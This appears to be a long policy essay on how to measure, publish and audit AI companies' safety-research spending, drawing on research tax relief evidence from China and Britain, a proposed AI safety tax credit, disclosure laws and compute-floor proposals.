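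Compute is easier to divide than people's time. Suppose a stage of training uses 100,000 chip-hours, and a tenth of the training material teaches the model to refuse dangerous requests. The company can attribute 10,000 chip-hours to safety. It can also train a version without that material and compare the compute used, whereas an agency can't sensibly build an insecure payments system for comparison. The two methods may give different figures. If the company would have replaced the safety material with other material, the stage would still have taken 100,000 chip-hours, and safety would have added none. The company would instead have given up whatever the model could have learned from the other material.

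Design decisions are at least as hard to cost in AI as in cybersecurity. If a company rejects a more capable design because people couldn't monitor it properly, it gives up performance and perhaps sales, but records no safety spending. A rule that counted only separate safety projects would give that company no credit and would encourage companies to move safety work from the teams that build the models, where it may do the most good, to a department whose costs are easier to report.

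## What companies do when tax relief depends on a label

The climate and cybersecurity figures came from public bodies, so they may be a poor guide to companies. Tax relief for research is a closer comparison for an AI company because it pays firms for putting spending in a favoured category. Tax offices also hold accounts detailed enough to show where some of that spending came from.

### A tax cut at 3 percent of sales

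China's InnoCom programme cut corporate tax to 15 percent for firms that qualified as high-tech. Before 2008 a firm had to spend at least 5 percent of its sales on research and development, and Chinese-owned firms that didn't qualify paid 33 percent tax. In 2008 the government lowered the ordinary rate to 25 percent and changed the spending threshold to 6 percent for small firms, 4 percent for medium-sized firms and 3 percent for large firms (those with sales above 200 million yuan, about $30 million). Firms also had to employ enough graduates, sell mostly high-tech products and pass a special audit.

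A firm that crossed the threshold paid the lower rate on all its profit. Suppose a large firm has sales of 1,000 million yuan, profit of 100 million, research spending of 22 million and other administrative costs of 60 million. It needs to report another 8 million of research to reach 3 percent of sales, which would cut its tax from 25 million yuan to 15 million.

*Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) uses tax records from 2008 to 2011, covering about 300,000 manufacturers in each year, to count how many firms reported each level of research spending. Firms bunched just above the threshold for their own size and not at the thresholds for other sizes. Large foreign-owned firms didn't bunch before 2008, when they already had low tax rates, but did once the reform took those rates away. The paper compares the actual distribution with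 the smooth one expected without the programme, and estimates that the programme raised reported research spending in 2011 by 25 percent among large firms near the threshold, 17 percent among medium-sized ones and 10 percent among small ones.

Bunching alone doesn't prove relabelling, because the firms might really have done more research. But Chinese accounting rules class research as an administrative expense, alongside office salaries, travel and equipment. If the firm in the example raises its research spending to 30 million yuan by hiring researchers, its other administrative costs stay at 60 million. If it reaches 30 million by relabelling office costs, those other costs fall to 52 million.

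Chen and colleagues found such a fall. Among large firms, other administrative costs dropped at the threshold by 0.8 percent of sales, about a quarter of the research spending they needed to qualify. The drop was 1.4 percent of sales for small firms and 1.3 percent for medium-sized firms. Each group's drop came at its own threshold, and the researchers found no similar manipulation of other costs or of sales.

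To estimate how much research was relabelled, they built a model in which each firm weighs the tax saving against the cost of real research and the risk of punishment, and fitted it to the data for large firms. In the model, firms that responded to the tax cut had relabelled 24.2 percent of their reported research on average. The share ranged from 4.3 percent at the tenth percentile to 42.3 percent at the ninetieth, and firms with poorer opportunities for research relabelled more. The programme also increased real research, by 16.4 percent at the median responding firm.

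Some of the fall in administrative costs may have been legitimate. A firm with a new reason to keep careful accounts might find research it had recorded as office costs, or it might actually move money from administration to research. The researchers reran the model assuming that a quarter of the fall was real, and their other estimates hardly changed. The 24.2 percent is still a model estimate, and the drop in costs is more direct evidence.

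### Thresholds and smooth subsidies

A threshold makes relabelling unusually profitable for firms just below it. The firm in the example saves 10 million yuan by relabelling 8 million. A smooth subsidy, such as a 20 percent credit on research above a base of 22 million, would pay it only 1.6 million for relabelling the same amount. A firm 1 million yuan short of the threshold would gain 10 million by relabelling that last million, against 0.2 million under the credit. Firms can also fall short by accident when sales are higher than expected, and they can still reclassify expenses at the end of the year, when it may be too late to start a research project.

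A tax credit with no threshold gives more firms a reason to relabel their spending. A firm far below the Chinese threshold, or well above it, gains nothing by relabelling a little, but under a credit every extra claim reduces its tax bill. The tax office must therefore watch all claimants instead of the smaller number who apply for special status.

Chen and colleagues simulated replacing InnoCom with an American-style credit. Without relabelling, the credit was far cheaper for the real research it produced. If firms relabelled 24 percent of their research under either policy, the credit cost more, at 4.13 against 2.5 for InnoCom on a measure of lost tax relative to extra research. The two cost the same when relabelling under the credit was about 14 percent. A government that can closely inspect firms near a threshold may therefore do better with a threshold than a credit, even though the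 threshold gives those firms a stronger motive to cheat.

A compute floor is also a threshold, so a company just below it would have the same motive to relabel, especially if its total compute grew faster than planned.

### What the British tax authority found

British research tax relief generally increases with the amount a company claims. For years, the tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), only partly knew how many claims were wrong. It then began detailed checks on random samples of claims from small and medium-sized firms. HMRC's *Approach to Research and Development tax reliefs 2023 to 2024* (2024) puts error and fraud at 17.6 percent of the relief for 2021–22, or £1.3 billion. The rate was 25.8 percent in the scheme for smaller firms, where about half of claims were at least partly wrong and 30 percent were entirely wrong.

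"Error and fraud" covers everything from honest mistakes to deliberate false claims, so these rates don't measure cheating alone. One common error is claiming for spending that wasn't part of any qualifying research. HMRC gives the invented but typical case of a restaurant whose adviser persuades it that developing recipes counts. The restaurant receives £4,000, pays the adviser £1,600, and a year later has to return the full £4,000 with interest.

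HMRC raised its compliance staff for the relief from about 100 in 2020–21 to over 500, and it increased the share of claims it checked from 10 percent in 2022–23 to 17 percent in 2023–24. From August 2023, every claimant had to submit a form with additional information and name both a responsible company officer and any adviser. Before then, around half of claimants had sent no supporting information. HMRC also stopped most advisers from receiving payments on their clients' behalf, because more than 90 percent of claims that were fraudulent or showed signs of fraud had directed the payment to an adviser.

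Claims from smaller firms fell by 23 percent between 2021–22 and 2022–23. The value of claims fell most in the arts, entertainment and hospitality, where inspectors expect little research. This suggests that many of the missing claims were weak, though some eligible firms may have given up claiming too.

The estimated rate of error and fraud fell to 9.9 percent for 2022–23, according to Bloomberg Tax's *UK Sees Drop in R&D Credit Fraud, Rising Large Businesses Risks* (2025). HMRC's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026) gives 6.4 percent for 2023–24 and a provisional 5.3 percent, or £475 million, for 2025–26. HMRC attributes the latest improvement to the information form and new versions of the relief. Because HMRC changed so much at once, nobody can say how much each measure achieved. The National Audit Office still considered the remaining errors large enough to qualify its opinion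 on the 2025–26 accounts.

The provisional rate is 11 percent for smaller firms but only 1.3 percent for large businesses. HMRC reviews every claim from a large business and encourages these companies to raise doubtful points with a named official before they file. Outside the large-business teams, checks took an average of 246 days in 2023–24, which is often longer than the gap between an AI company's major models.

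### A tax credit for AI safety

*AI Security Tax Incentive* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes similar relief for AI companies through a 25 percent tax credit for research on AI security and for responsible development. The credit would last ten years unless Congress renewed it. To qualify, a company would have to work in one of eight areas, spend more than it had the year before, publish its findings and maintain a public policy on how it handles dangerous capabilities. Axios (2025) reported that the group set out in March 2025 to persuade Republicans to include the credit in a budget bill.

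The eight areas are governance, security, safety, bias and fairness, alignment, transparency, data privacy, and human-AI collaboration. This list is broader than most of the definitions under "Where safety research ends and capability research begins". That section's invented company, whose eight projects cost $400 million, could claim for at least its broad total of $120 million, or $150 million if all its human-feedback training counted as alignment. If it met the other conditions, its credit would be $30 million to $37.5 million, compared with $5 million under the narrow definition.

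"Human-AI collaboration" is the broadest heading, because research on how people interact with AI could include much of the design work behind a commercial chatbot. Chinese firms mostly shifted costs between research and other administration, which auditors found hard to tell apart. They apparently did not manipulate their sales figures, which officials could check against other firms' invoices. At an AI company, safety research would be similarly hard to separate from product testing, network security and interface design.

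The US Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service would run the credit and could narrow the definitions with help from other agencies. They would need to specify how to split mixed work, which the proposal doesn't cover. Even then, the British experience suggests that a legal definition achieves little until inspectors apply it to individual claims.

### How to beat last year's figure

The requirement to exceed the previous year's spending is meant to stop companies from collecting the credit for work they already do. Its effect depends on whether the 25 percent applies to all qualifying spending or only to the increase. In *AI Security Tax Incentives*, a longer explanation for the same group, Haykel gives the example of a company with $40 million of qualifying spending and multiplies the whole amount by 25 percent to get $10 million. (Haykel then describes the $10 million as income exempt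 from tax, which would save only $2.1 million at the American corporate rate of 21 percent. A true credit would take $10 million off the tax bill.)

If the rate applies to all of a company's spending, the previous year's spending becomes a threshold much like the Chinese one. A company that spends exactly $40 million two years running gets nothing in the second year, but if it spends $40.1 million in the second year, it gets just over $10 million. The table shows, in millions of dollars, what a company could collect over two years if it had spent $40 million the year before.

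| What the company does | Reported spending, years 1 and 2 | Credit on all spending | Credit on the increase only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps spending the same amount | 40, 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Adds 10 of new research each year | 50, 50 | 12.5 | 2.5 |
| Relabels 10 of existing product tests | 50, 50 | 12.5 | 2.5 |
| Relabels 5 in year 1 and another 5 in year 2 | 45, 50 | 23.8 | 2.5 |
| Delays 20 of research from year 1 to year 2 | 20, 60 | 15 | 10 |

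A company that relabels its product tests gets the same credit as one that pays for new research, without spending anything extra. It gains most by relabelling slowly. A company with $10 million of existing tests could relabel $1 million of them each year for the credit's full ten years and collect about $114 million. If the credit applied only to the increase in spending, the company would collect $2.5 million.

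That change does much less to stop a company from lowering its base year. The company in the last row does the same $80 million of research over two years that it would have done anyway, and still collects $10 million. It could repeat this every two years. It might not have to delay any research if it could arrange for a large bill to arrive in January instead of December.

Two changes would help. Companies could recalculate last year's spending under this year's definitions, so that the relabelled tests appeared in both years and earned no credit. The government could also use an average of several earlier years as the base, as the American research credit typically does. Under a credit on the increase in spending, a three-year average would reduce what the company that delays its research collects from $10 million to $6.7 million.

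Fast growth creates a different problem, which neither repair solves. Suppose a company's research budget triples from $100 million to $300 million while safety's share falls from 6 to 3 percent. Its safety spending rises from $6 million to $9 million, so it qualifies for the credit even though safety is now a smaller part of its research. The Chinese rule avoided this by measuring research against the current year's sales. The credit would also give nothing to a company that already spent heavily on safety and kept doing so.

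### Publication and the other conditions

Haykel argues that published findings would give outsiders a simple way to judge whether the credit was supporting meaningful research. The British information form gives this argument some support, since a company that has to describe its research may be less willing to claim for a recipe. But outsiders can't tell from a paper on a new safety test whether the test cost $1 million or $10 million. A company could also meet the condition without doing new work, by relabeling its existing product tests and publishing the results. And it could redact findings for security reasons, sometimes properly, in which case outsiders would have the least to read about the most dangerous capabilities.

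The British form also went to officials who could open an enquiry and recover the money. Americans for Responsible Innovation would have the tax authorities administer the credit, but it doesn't propose the kind of random inspections that revealed the size of the British problem.

Requiring companies to have a public policy would do little to limit claims. Haykel notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already have suitable policies. China's extra conditions were more demanding. Chen and colleagues estimate that in 2009 and 2011, 50 to 64 percent of the large firms that could have moved up to the threshold didn't.

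A company that makes no profit might also not benefit from the credit. OpenAI, for example, ran at a loss in 2025, so a credit against that year's tax would have given it little immediate reason to do more safety research. Haykel suggests that such companies could receive the credit as cash or sell it to others. Either option would give them more reason to do safety research, but also more reason to relabel other work as safety research.

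In *Racing to Safety* (2026), Eyal-Cohen and Arbel propose combining a research tax credit with incentives for customers to buy secure AI products. They would also take back tax benefits from unsafe developers and use the money to pay for public safety work. The threat of losing past benefits could make companies more careful. But it would deter relabelling only if companies also had to repay benefits for making false claims, since a company can exaggerate its research spending and still sell a safe product.

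### A handful of unusual claimants

The Chinese and British evidence comes from many thousands of ordinary firms, while only a few companies build the most advanced AI. A Chinese firm counted as large if it had sales of about $30 million a year. By the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic was taking in that much every few hours. Chen and colleagues' method also wouldn't work here, because five firms are too few to form a visible cluster above a threshold.

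Britain's 1.3 percent rate for large businesses is probably a better guide than the 11 percent for smaller ones. A tax office could inspect every AI company's claim, and employees or journalists might expose a blatant case. But inspectors can count only the errors they recognise, and they would know far less than the company about whether an experiment served safety or capability. An average rate would also mean little because the sums are so large that one company relabelling $500 million could outweigh honest claims from all the others.

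## What a credible published account would contain

Readers of a published safety spending figure need enough detail to recalculate it under their own assumptions, because they can't demand the publisher's records as a tax inspector can. A government or a large AI company could fit most of that detail on one page, with a supporting list of projects.

### What governments could add to their research statistics

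Governments already share a standard for counting research, the OECD's *Frascati Manual*, last revised in 2015. It defines research and development as work that adds to knowledge or finds new uses for it, and that is novel, creative, systematic, uncertain in its outcome, and recorded so that others can use or reproduce it. These criteria help classify monitoring work, because developing a better misuse detector meets them but running it on customers' conversations doesn't.

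Under the manual, governments also sort their research budgets by purpose, using fourteen objectives such as health, energy and defence. None is AI safety, so spending on it is split among several objectives. A grant to make medical AI more reliable would probably count as health, a military project on robustness as defence, and a university's theoretical work on oversight as the general advancement of knowledge.

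A label that cuts across the objectives would work better than a fifteenth objective, and statisticians already collect figures for biotechnology in roughly this way. A fifteenth objective wouldn't help much because officials normally assign a programme to its main objective. The medical grant would either stay in health and be left out of the safety total, or move to safety and make health research look smaller. Agencies would need to report an amount under the label, because a simple yes or no would have the same problem as the Rio markers.

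In the United States, a suitable place for such an account is the annual supplement to the president's budget that covers research on computing and networks. The supplement divides each agency's spending among areas such as AI, robotics, and cybersecurity and privacy. Its AI total also includes AI work that agencies have filed under the other areas. In the editions published up to 2024, the spending tables had no line for AI safety, although the government's 2023 plan for AI research listed the safety and security of AI systems as one of nine strategies. Officials could ask each agency to split the AI total it already reports into safety under each definition, mixed work, and everything else.

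An agency could classify its fifty largest AI awards one by one, classify a random sample of the rest, and publish the margin of error. Classifying every grant by hand would be slow, and American agencies have struggled even to count their cyber staff.

A credible account would have separate columns for money announced, awarded and paid out, because recording a three-year grant in one year can triple that year's apparent spending. Suppose a government announces a $60 million programme, with $10 million of it coming from a foundation. In the first year it awards grants worth $45 million and pays out $12 million. A minister could truthfully quote $60 million, $45 million or $12 million. The public money that reached researchers that year was $10 million, which is the $12 million paid out minus the foundation's one-sixth share.

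A government's account should also separate research from testing, standards and enforcement, since the British institute's headline budget combines several of these. It should keep counting programmes when they move between ministries; otherwise, Britain's recent reorganisation will look like a cut to zero.

### What a company should report

The most useful change a company could make would be to publish its narrow, middle and broad totals side by side. Each definition includes everything in the one before it, so the company can report how much each adds, and readers can choose which total to use. This removes the advantage of picking the broadest definition, which multiplied the safety total by six in the earlier example of eight projects.

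A credible account would list mixed work on separate lines, at full cost, and exclude it from the safety total. Otherwise the company could count whole mixed projects as safety spending, as Japan used to do with climate finance. If the company thinks half of its mixed work should count, it can argue for that in the text, and readers who disagree can apply another fraction.

A credible account should report dollars, staff and compute together, because the same safety effort can look large in one unit and tiny in another. It should count staff in full-time equivalents, so that a researcher who spends a quarter of the year on safety counts as a quarter. It should measure compute in the chip-hours teams actually used, converted to a single type of chip. Reporting compute this way would have avoided two of the problems with OpenAI's Superalignment pledge.

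The research total should match the research and development expense in the company's audited accounts, or the company should explain the difference. That gives the percentage a fixed base, which the call for one-third of "AI R&D" budgets lacked.

### A specimen for one year

Suppose a company employs 1,000 research staff at $1 million each and uses 400 million chip-hours for research at $2.50 an hour, for a total of $2 billion. The table shows what it might publish for 2026. The last two columns give its spending for 2025, first under the 2026 definitions and then as originally reported.

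| | 2026, $ millions | Staff | Chip-hours, millions | 2025 restated, $ millions | 2025 as first published, $ millions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety only: loss of control (narrow) | 60 | 50 | 4 | 40 | 40 |
| Safety only: added by the middle definition | 50 | 40 | 4 | 30 | 15 |
| Safety only: added by the broad definition | 30 | 25 | 2 | 20 | 20 |
| **All safety-only research** | **140** | **115** | **10** | **90** | **75** |
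| Mixed: loss of control (narrow) | 40 | 20 | 8 | 20 | 20 |
| Mixed: added by the middle definition | 180 | 80 | 40 | 90 | 90 |
| Mixed: added by the broad definition | 40 | 30 | 4 | 20 | 20 |
| **All mixed research** | **260** | **130** | **52** | **130** | **130** |
| Capability research | 1,600 | 755 | 338 | 780 | 795 |
| **Research total** | **2,000** | **1,000** | **400** | **1,000** | **1,000** |
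| *Outside the research total* | | | | | |
| Running safety classifiers | 90 | 15 | 30 | 35 | 35 |
| Protecting model weights | 40 | 30 | 4 | 20 | 20 |
| Grants paid to outside safety researchers | 12 | | | 5 | 5 |
| Grants promised but unpaid at year end | 18 | | | 10 | 10 |

Anyone can work out the safety share from this using their own rule. In the next table, the lower figure in each range excludes all mixed work and the higher figure includes all of it.

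| Definition | Share of dollars | Share of staff | Share of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 3–5% | 5–7% | 1–3% |
| Middle | 5.5–16.5% | 9–19% | 2–14% |
| Broad | 7–20% | 11.5–24.5% | 2.5–15.5% |

A reader who prefers the middle definition and counts half of the mixed work gets 11 percent of dollars. The ranges are wide mostly because of one line, the $180 million of mixed work that the middle definition adds, so an outsider who wanted to challenge the company would know to examine that line.

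The columns for 2025 matter because the company has reclassified $15 million of testing, which it called capability research last year and now calls safety. Against the 2025 figures first published, safety-only research under the middle definition would appear to have doubled, from $55 million to $110 million, and to have stayed at 5.5 percent of the total. With 2025 restated, it rose by 57 percent, from $70 million to $110 million, and its share fell from 7 to 5.5 percent. Britain's government did not restate its earlier climate finance figures in this way.

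The research total excludes grants because the recipients will report the same money when they spend it. The company began the year with $10 million in promised but unpaid grants, promised another $20 million and paid out $12 million, which leaves $18 million unpaid. A press release would probably include only the $20 million in new promises.

### The list behind the table

Many climate projects were described in too little detail for outsiders to judge them. A company's list should therefore give the danger each project addresses, how the work is meant to reduce it, the category and the cost, so that outsiders can dispute the label. For example, an entry might describe training a model to admit ignorance so that it gives fewer confident wrong answers about medicines. The entry would list 6 staff, 3.2 million chip-hours and a cost of $14 million. It would classify the project as mixed work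 under the middle definition because the training also raised the model's scores on general knowledge.

The company could list each safety or mixed project above $5 million and group the rest by subject, because a list of every small experiment would overwhelm readers. The specimen has $400 million of such work, so at most 80 projects could exceed that threshold, and probably far fewer would.

The list contains only projects that the company labelled as safety or mixed, so outsiders can find work that doesn't belong there but not safety work that the company left out. Most of the climate studies had the same limitation. It matters less here as long as companies are tempted to overstate their safety spending, but a company that expected a rule based on *growth* in that spending would have reason to understate it at first.

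### What accounting rules require

American accounting rules already require companies to disclose the total for the research table. Companies must charge most research and development costs to the year in which they occur and report the annual sum, but they don't have to say what the research was for. The rules also don't count routine testing during commercial production as research, so some safety checks on released models may be recorded among the costs of serving customers.

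In November 2024 the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which sets American accounting rules, issued a rule requiring listed companies to break down their main expense lines by type, including staff pay and depreciation. The rule applies to financial years beginning after 15 December 2026, so most companies will first publish the breakdown in early 2028.

If the example company were publicly listed and rented all its chips, the note to its accounts would show $1 billion of pay within research expense. The other $1 billion would mostly be rent for compute, which the company might only have to describe in words. If it owned the chips, much of their cost would appear as depreciation. Neither version would separate safety from capability research, but outsiders would no longer have to guess the research payroll, as they do now for Anthropic.

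### What AI laws require

The European Union comes closest to asking companies about their safety resources. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) commits companies with the most advanced models to give the people who manage severe risks appropriate staff, money, information and compute. Testers must have "adequate compute budgets" and enough engineers, and should usually get at least 20 working days. Companies must describe these testing resources in a report to the EU's AI Office when they put a model on the market.

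The code sets no minimum amount and doesn't define "adequate" in dollars or chip-hours. It requires companies to describe only the resources for testing, which leaves out most alignment and interpretability research. The public gets less information than the AI Office does, because companies have to publish only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The summary must describe the results of the risk assessment and the safeguards, but not resources, and companies can remove sensitive commercial information.

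Signing the code is voluntary, but the EU's AI law also binds companies that don't sign. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list.

California's SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and a report with each new frontier model. Developers must describe their thresholds, safeguards, use of outside assessors and internal governance. These provisions don't require them to disclose how much money, staff or compute goes to safety. A company with only two people running its safety programme could comply in full if it described the programme accurately.

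The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same revenue threshold and nearly the same list of topics, and it doesn't require developers to disclose safety spending either. The governor signed the final amendments in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state opened registration for large developers on 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

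New York could ask for spending figures later without passing another law. The Act lets the new state office that administers it consider further reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. Large developers must also file a statement every two years with whatever information the office requires. The Act's examples of further requirements concern incidents and safety frameworks, so a company told to publish its safety budget might argue that the office had exceeded its authority.

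Both state laws could already affect figures that companies volunteer. They forbid materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A company that claimed to spend 20 percent of its compute on preventing loss of control, when it spent 2 percent, might well break these laws. A company that reached 20 percent by using a broad definition and counting mixed work generously probably wouldn't, especially if it published the definition and its rule for mixed work. Publishing no figure avoids this legal risk, which gives companies a small reason to stay silent.

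Federal law adds little. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, published by IFP in August 2026, Fist, Khan and colleagues recount that the US government used emergency powers in January 2024 to collect information privately from AI developers. It proposed a permanent reporting rule that September but never finalised it. They suggest that companies publish how they divide compute among tasks such as pre-training, other kinds of training and serving customers, but their examples don't include safety research as a separate task. They also want the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation to draw up guidelines on dividing resources between capability research and work on monitoring, control and alignment. It would be hard to tell whether anyone followed those guidelines unless the published breakdown listed safety research separately.

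### The case against publishing a share

Some people who care a lot about safety would still prefer that companies not publish a percentage. They have four main reasons, and a better table would only partly address some of them.

Safety work is hard to count separately because it is part of development, much as security is part of designing a good computer system. The table's lines for mixed work can capture some of it if staff estimate how they divide their time. They can't capture the cost of turning down a more capable design. The company could describe such decisions in a paragraph beside the table without estimating their cost, but its reported safety share would still be too low.

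A related worry is that efficient work looks small when measured by its share of spending. One recital in the EU's code, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, treats equal or better safety at lower cost as an advance worth wider adoption, but a spending share makes the more expensive work look better. The share can also change even if the research stays the same. If the price of a chip-hour fell by half in the specimen, safety-only research under the broad definition would rise from 7 to 8.5 percent of spending, because it depends less on chips than capability research does. Staff and chip-hours wouldn't change, so a reader with all three columns could spot the cause. No column shows whether the research worked, so a company that solved a problem cheaply would have to demonstrate that with results.

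The best-supported objection is that targets distort behaviour, with evidence from climate donors and from Chinese firms near a tax threshold. Campaigners would soon rank companies by a published share, even though it isn't a target. Several shares are harder to game than one. A company that reclassified product tests as safety spending would have to include them in the project list, restate last year's figures and explain why its capability research had shrunk.

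A speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on FAR.AI's website, similarly argues that companies find it harder to game a single measure when it serves a higher goal, such as keeping risk to an acceptable level. For spending, this suggests asking what a company's safety work is supposed to achieve before asking whether 8 percent is enough. It would also help to start publishing before any law sets a minimum, so that a few years of figures predate the pressure to meet it. Even those figures wouldn't be entirely free of that pressure, because companies can already read the proposals for compute floors.

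Companies may also object that the figures would reveal their strategy. Rivals could infer from a sudden jump in chip-hours for capability research that a large training run was under way, and attackers could learn from a project list which weakness worried the safety team. Fist and colleagues think such concerns are manageable for most information other than new breakthroughs, because leading companies already understand the industry's general technical trends. They also think the public interest in how far a company has automated its research outweighs commercial sensitivity. They favour disclosure, but their judgement gets some support from the fact that Anthropic and OpenAI have both chosen to publish a few figures on how they use their chips.

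Annual totals, released six months late and rounded to the nearest million, would reveal little to a competitor about next month's plans. For the project list, companies could borrow a rule from California and New York, which let developers remove trade secrets and security details from published documents if they describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. The specimen company could withhold the description of a sensitive project but still include its cost in the table, and state how much of the $400 million went to undescribed projects. Readers could then judge how much the list leaves out. Few people would mind if undescribed projects came to $20 million, but the list would be nearly useless if they came to $300 million.

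Fist and colleagues don't think the law should force companies to publish how they divide their compute. They would limit mandatory public disclosure to risk management, such as safety frameworks and incident reports. Safety spending could reasonably be included or left out, since it is both a business figure and a sign of how seriously a company manages risk. Voluntary disclosure would spare companies a badly drafted rule, but those that devote the smallest share to safety would be the least likely to publish, and each of the others could choose its own format. At first, an agreed format matters more than a mandate. Only a handful of companies are at the frontier, so if two or three published the same table for the same year, the absence of the others would be fairly conspicuous.

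## How outsiders could check a company's account

A published table lets readers recalculate a company's safety share, but they still have to trust the numbers in it. Those numbers would be harder to trust if a law set a compute floor, because companies would have more reason to relabel other work as safety research. Lifland and colleagues, who proposed such a floor in August 2026, doubt that a regulator could reliably separate safety research from capability research. They therefore suggest enforcing the floor either by having auditors classify the work as well as they can or by having companies publish what they do with the compute, so that classification matters less.

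### Auditors who classify the work

An auditor would probably start with job records, which show who ran each computing job, when, on how many chips and for which project. The auditor would then read the project approvals, where managers write down a purpose before anyone knows the result. To test that purpose, the auditor could ask an engineer in an interview whether the team would have run the experiment without a safety label, and what the product team did with the results.

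These sources can suggest different purposes for the same work. Job records might show that a team spent 3 million chip-hours training a model on medical questions. The approval might describe an effort to reduce confident wrong answers, while an engineer recalls that the work began after a hospital cancelled its contract. The auditor would reasonably call this mixed work. Approvals also become less reliable once a floor exists, because managers will write them with the auditor in mind, much as aid officials can rewrite a project's description without changing the project.

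In Lifland and colleagues' version, auditors would also estimate how much the company could gain by using any capability insights from its safety research in its leading models. The regulator would adjust the floor based on those gains. Lifland and colleagues prefer publication but consider this approach competitive with it.

### Publication in place of classification

Under the publication rule, a company would have to use at least about 5 percent of its compute for safety research at first, and perhaps 25 percent later. It would publish the results and code of every job that counted towards the minimum. With prior approval, it could withhold some code, such as code that reveals a model's architecture, and its researchers could ask outside auditors for further redactions case by case. The auditors would see the full records and make sure the company still published any capability progress.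 A company could also meet the minimum by donating compute to non-profit safety groups.

Lifland and colleagues argue that a company would gain little by hiding capability research in its safety allocation, because it would pay for all of the research and then hand the results to its competitors. They chose a low starting floor so that companies would do little harm even if they spent the whole allocation on capabilities. Regulators would adjust the rules until they saw useful safety research without too much capability progress, and only then raise the floor.

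The increase would be very large. Anthropic's compute expense was $9.86 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so a 5 percent floor would have required about $490 million that quarter and a 25 percent floor about $2.5 billion, which is more than three times what foundations and governments committed in all of 2025. If research took 73 percent of Anthropic's total compute, the company's July estimate implies that safety research took at most about 4.4 percent. That is close to the lower floor, but only published work would count toward it.

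The incentive to avoid capability research may also be weaker than it looks. Once a floor applies, the company has to spend the compute on published work of some kind, so the cost of the chips no longer deters it from capability research. The remaining deterrent is that publication helps rivals, which would restrain leading companies more than those catching up. A leader that published a new training method would lose its advantage. A company that was catching up using methods its rivals already knew would lose almost nothing by publishing, and it might well prefer capability research to safety research that brings in no sales.

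Outsiders can't verify amounts from published papers either. A company could fill its quota by repeating one experiment fifty times, and readers of the resulting paper couldn't tell how many chips the company had used, so auditors would still need the job records.

### What safety research might lose

Lifland and colleagues admit that publication could make the research less useful. Some safety questions concern a company's secret production systems, such as whether a monitor works on the model due for release next month. If researchers must publish their code, the company may give them an older or simpler system, and the results may not apply to the production system. More exceptions to the publication rule would help, but auditors would have to judge each one, which is some of the work that publication was meant to avoid.

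This problem probably gets worse as the floor rises. Most large companies could find enough publishable research to fill 5 percent of their compute, but filling 25 percent without touching production systems would be much harder. A sensible compromise would be to accept published work without classifying it and have auditors classify only what the company keeps secret. If a company published four-fifths of its safety research, measured in compute, the auditors would have only a fifth left to classify.

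An employee of METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, argues for much broader openness in a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence. METR had sent companies a questionnaire about the risk of losing control of their models. Every question needed an obvious link to that risk, which ruled out even basic requests, such as one for a detailed description of the training process. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers. A friend of the employee compared the exercise to checking a building's security by asking whether anyone knew of unlocked doors.

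The author argues that if companies published all their research, outsiders could check it themselves, and researchers at rival companies would have both the expertise and the incentive to point out violations. But companies would lose extremely valuable secrets, and the United States would give up much of its lead over China. The author expects to settle for a more limited system that relies on outside auditors.

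### Objections from readers

Commenters on the AI Futures Project's blog raised legal problems first. One pointed out that no federal statute mentions compute allocation. The government could try to apply the Defense Production Act, but Congress wrote that law to increase factory production, not reduce it. The same commenter estimated that a new law would take four to six years to produce an enforceable rule. Members of Lifland's group give median dates between 2027 and 2030 for AI that can fully automate coding, so the rule could easily arrive too late.

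Another reader replied that Congress had passed emergency laws within days after the attacks of September 2001 and during the pandemic. Congress can pass a law that quickly, but officials would still need time to hire auditors and decide what counts as safety research.

One reader thought the proposal defined safety too narrowly and wanted part of the allocation to go to studying whether AI systems can suffer. The publication rule could accommodate this fairly easily because it doesn't depend on a precise definition of safety, but auditors who classify the work would need to know whether such research counts.

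Others didn't trust the government with such powers. Lifland and colleagues partly share this concern, which is one reason they would start with compute shares rather than official ratings of each company's risk. The same percentage would apply to every company, and a corrupt official would find it harder to disguise a favour under a numerical rule.

### What compute records can and cannot show

Gan, drawing on earlier research, notes that chip monitoring can verify rules on large training runs and that cloud providers can tell whether a customer is training a model or serving one. A large training run keeps thousands of chips working together for weeks, whereas the load from serving a model rises and falls with customers' requests. Records of chip use could expose a company that claimed more safety compute than it used, or that delayed nearly all of it until December.

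Records of chip use can't show what the work was for. Suppose two teams each train the same model for 1,000 chip-hours, one to make it refuse questions about weapons and the other to improve its knowledge of tax law. The chips do almost identical work in both cases. Even training and serving can be hard to tell apart, because testing a model or generating training data with it looks much like answering customers.

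A company could make research compute look like compute for serving customers by having an outside firm buy access to its model, generate training data and send the data back. To prevent this, Lifland and colleagues would ban companies from buying AI-generated data from outside or training on customers' data. They also suggest funding software that can prove facts about a computation without exposing the company's secrets. Such a proof could confirm that a particular program had run, but people would still have to judge the program's purpose.

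Most companies would first need better records than the best-effort labels behind Anthropic's 6 percent. They could easily require staff to choose a label and enter a one-line purpose whenever they submit a large job. Labels written at the time would be more convincing than labels managers assign at the end of the year, when they know how far short of the floor the company is.

### What is worth finding out

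Gan's economic model suggests that auditors should pay particular attention to whether safety research also advances capability. In one part of the model, a regulator must divide compute among capability research, safety research and customers before knowing how safety research works. Gan considers 13 possibilities, including that safety research produces knowledge unusually slowly, that its findings lose value as models improve, and that it speeds up capability.

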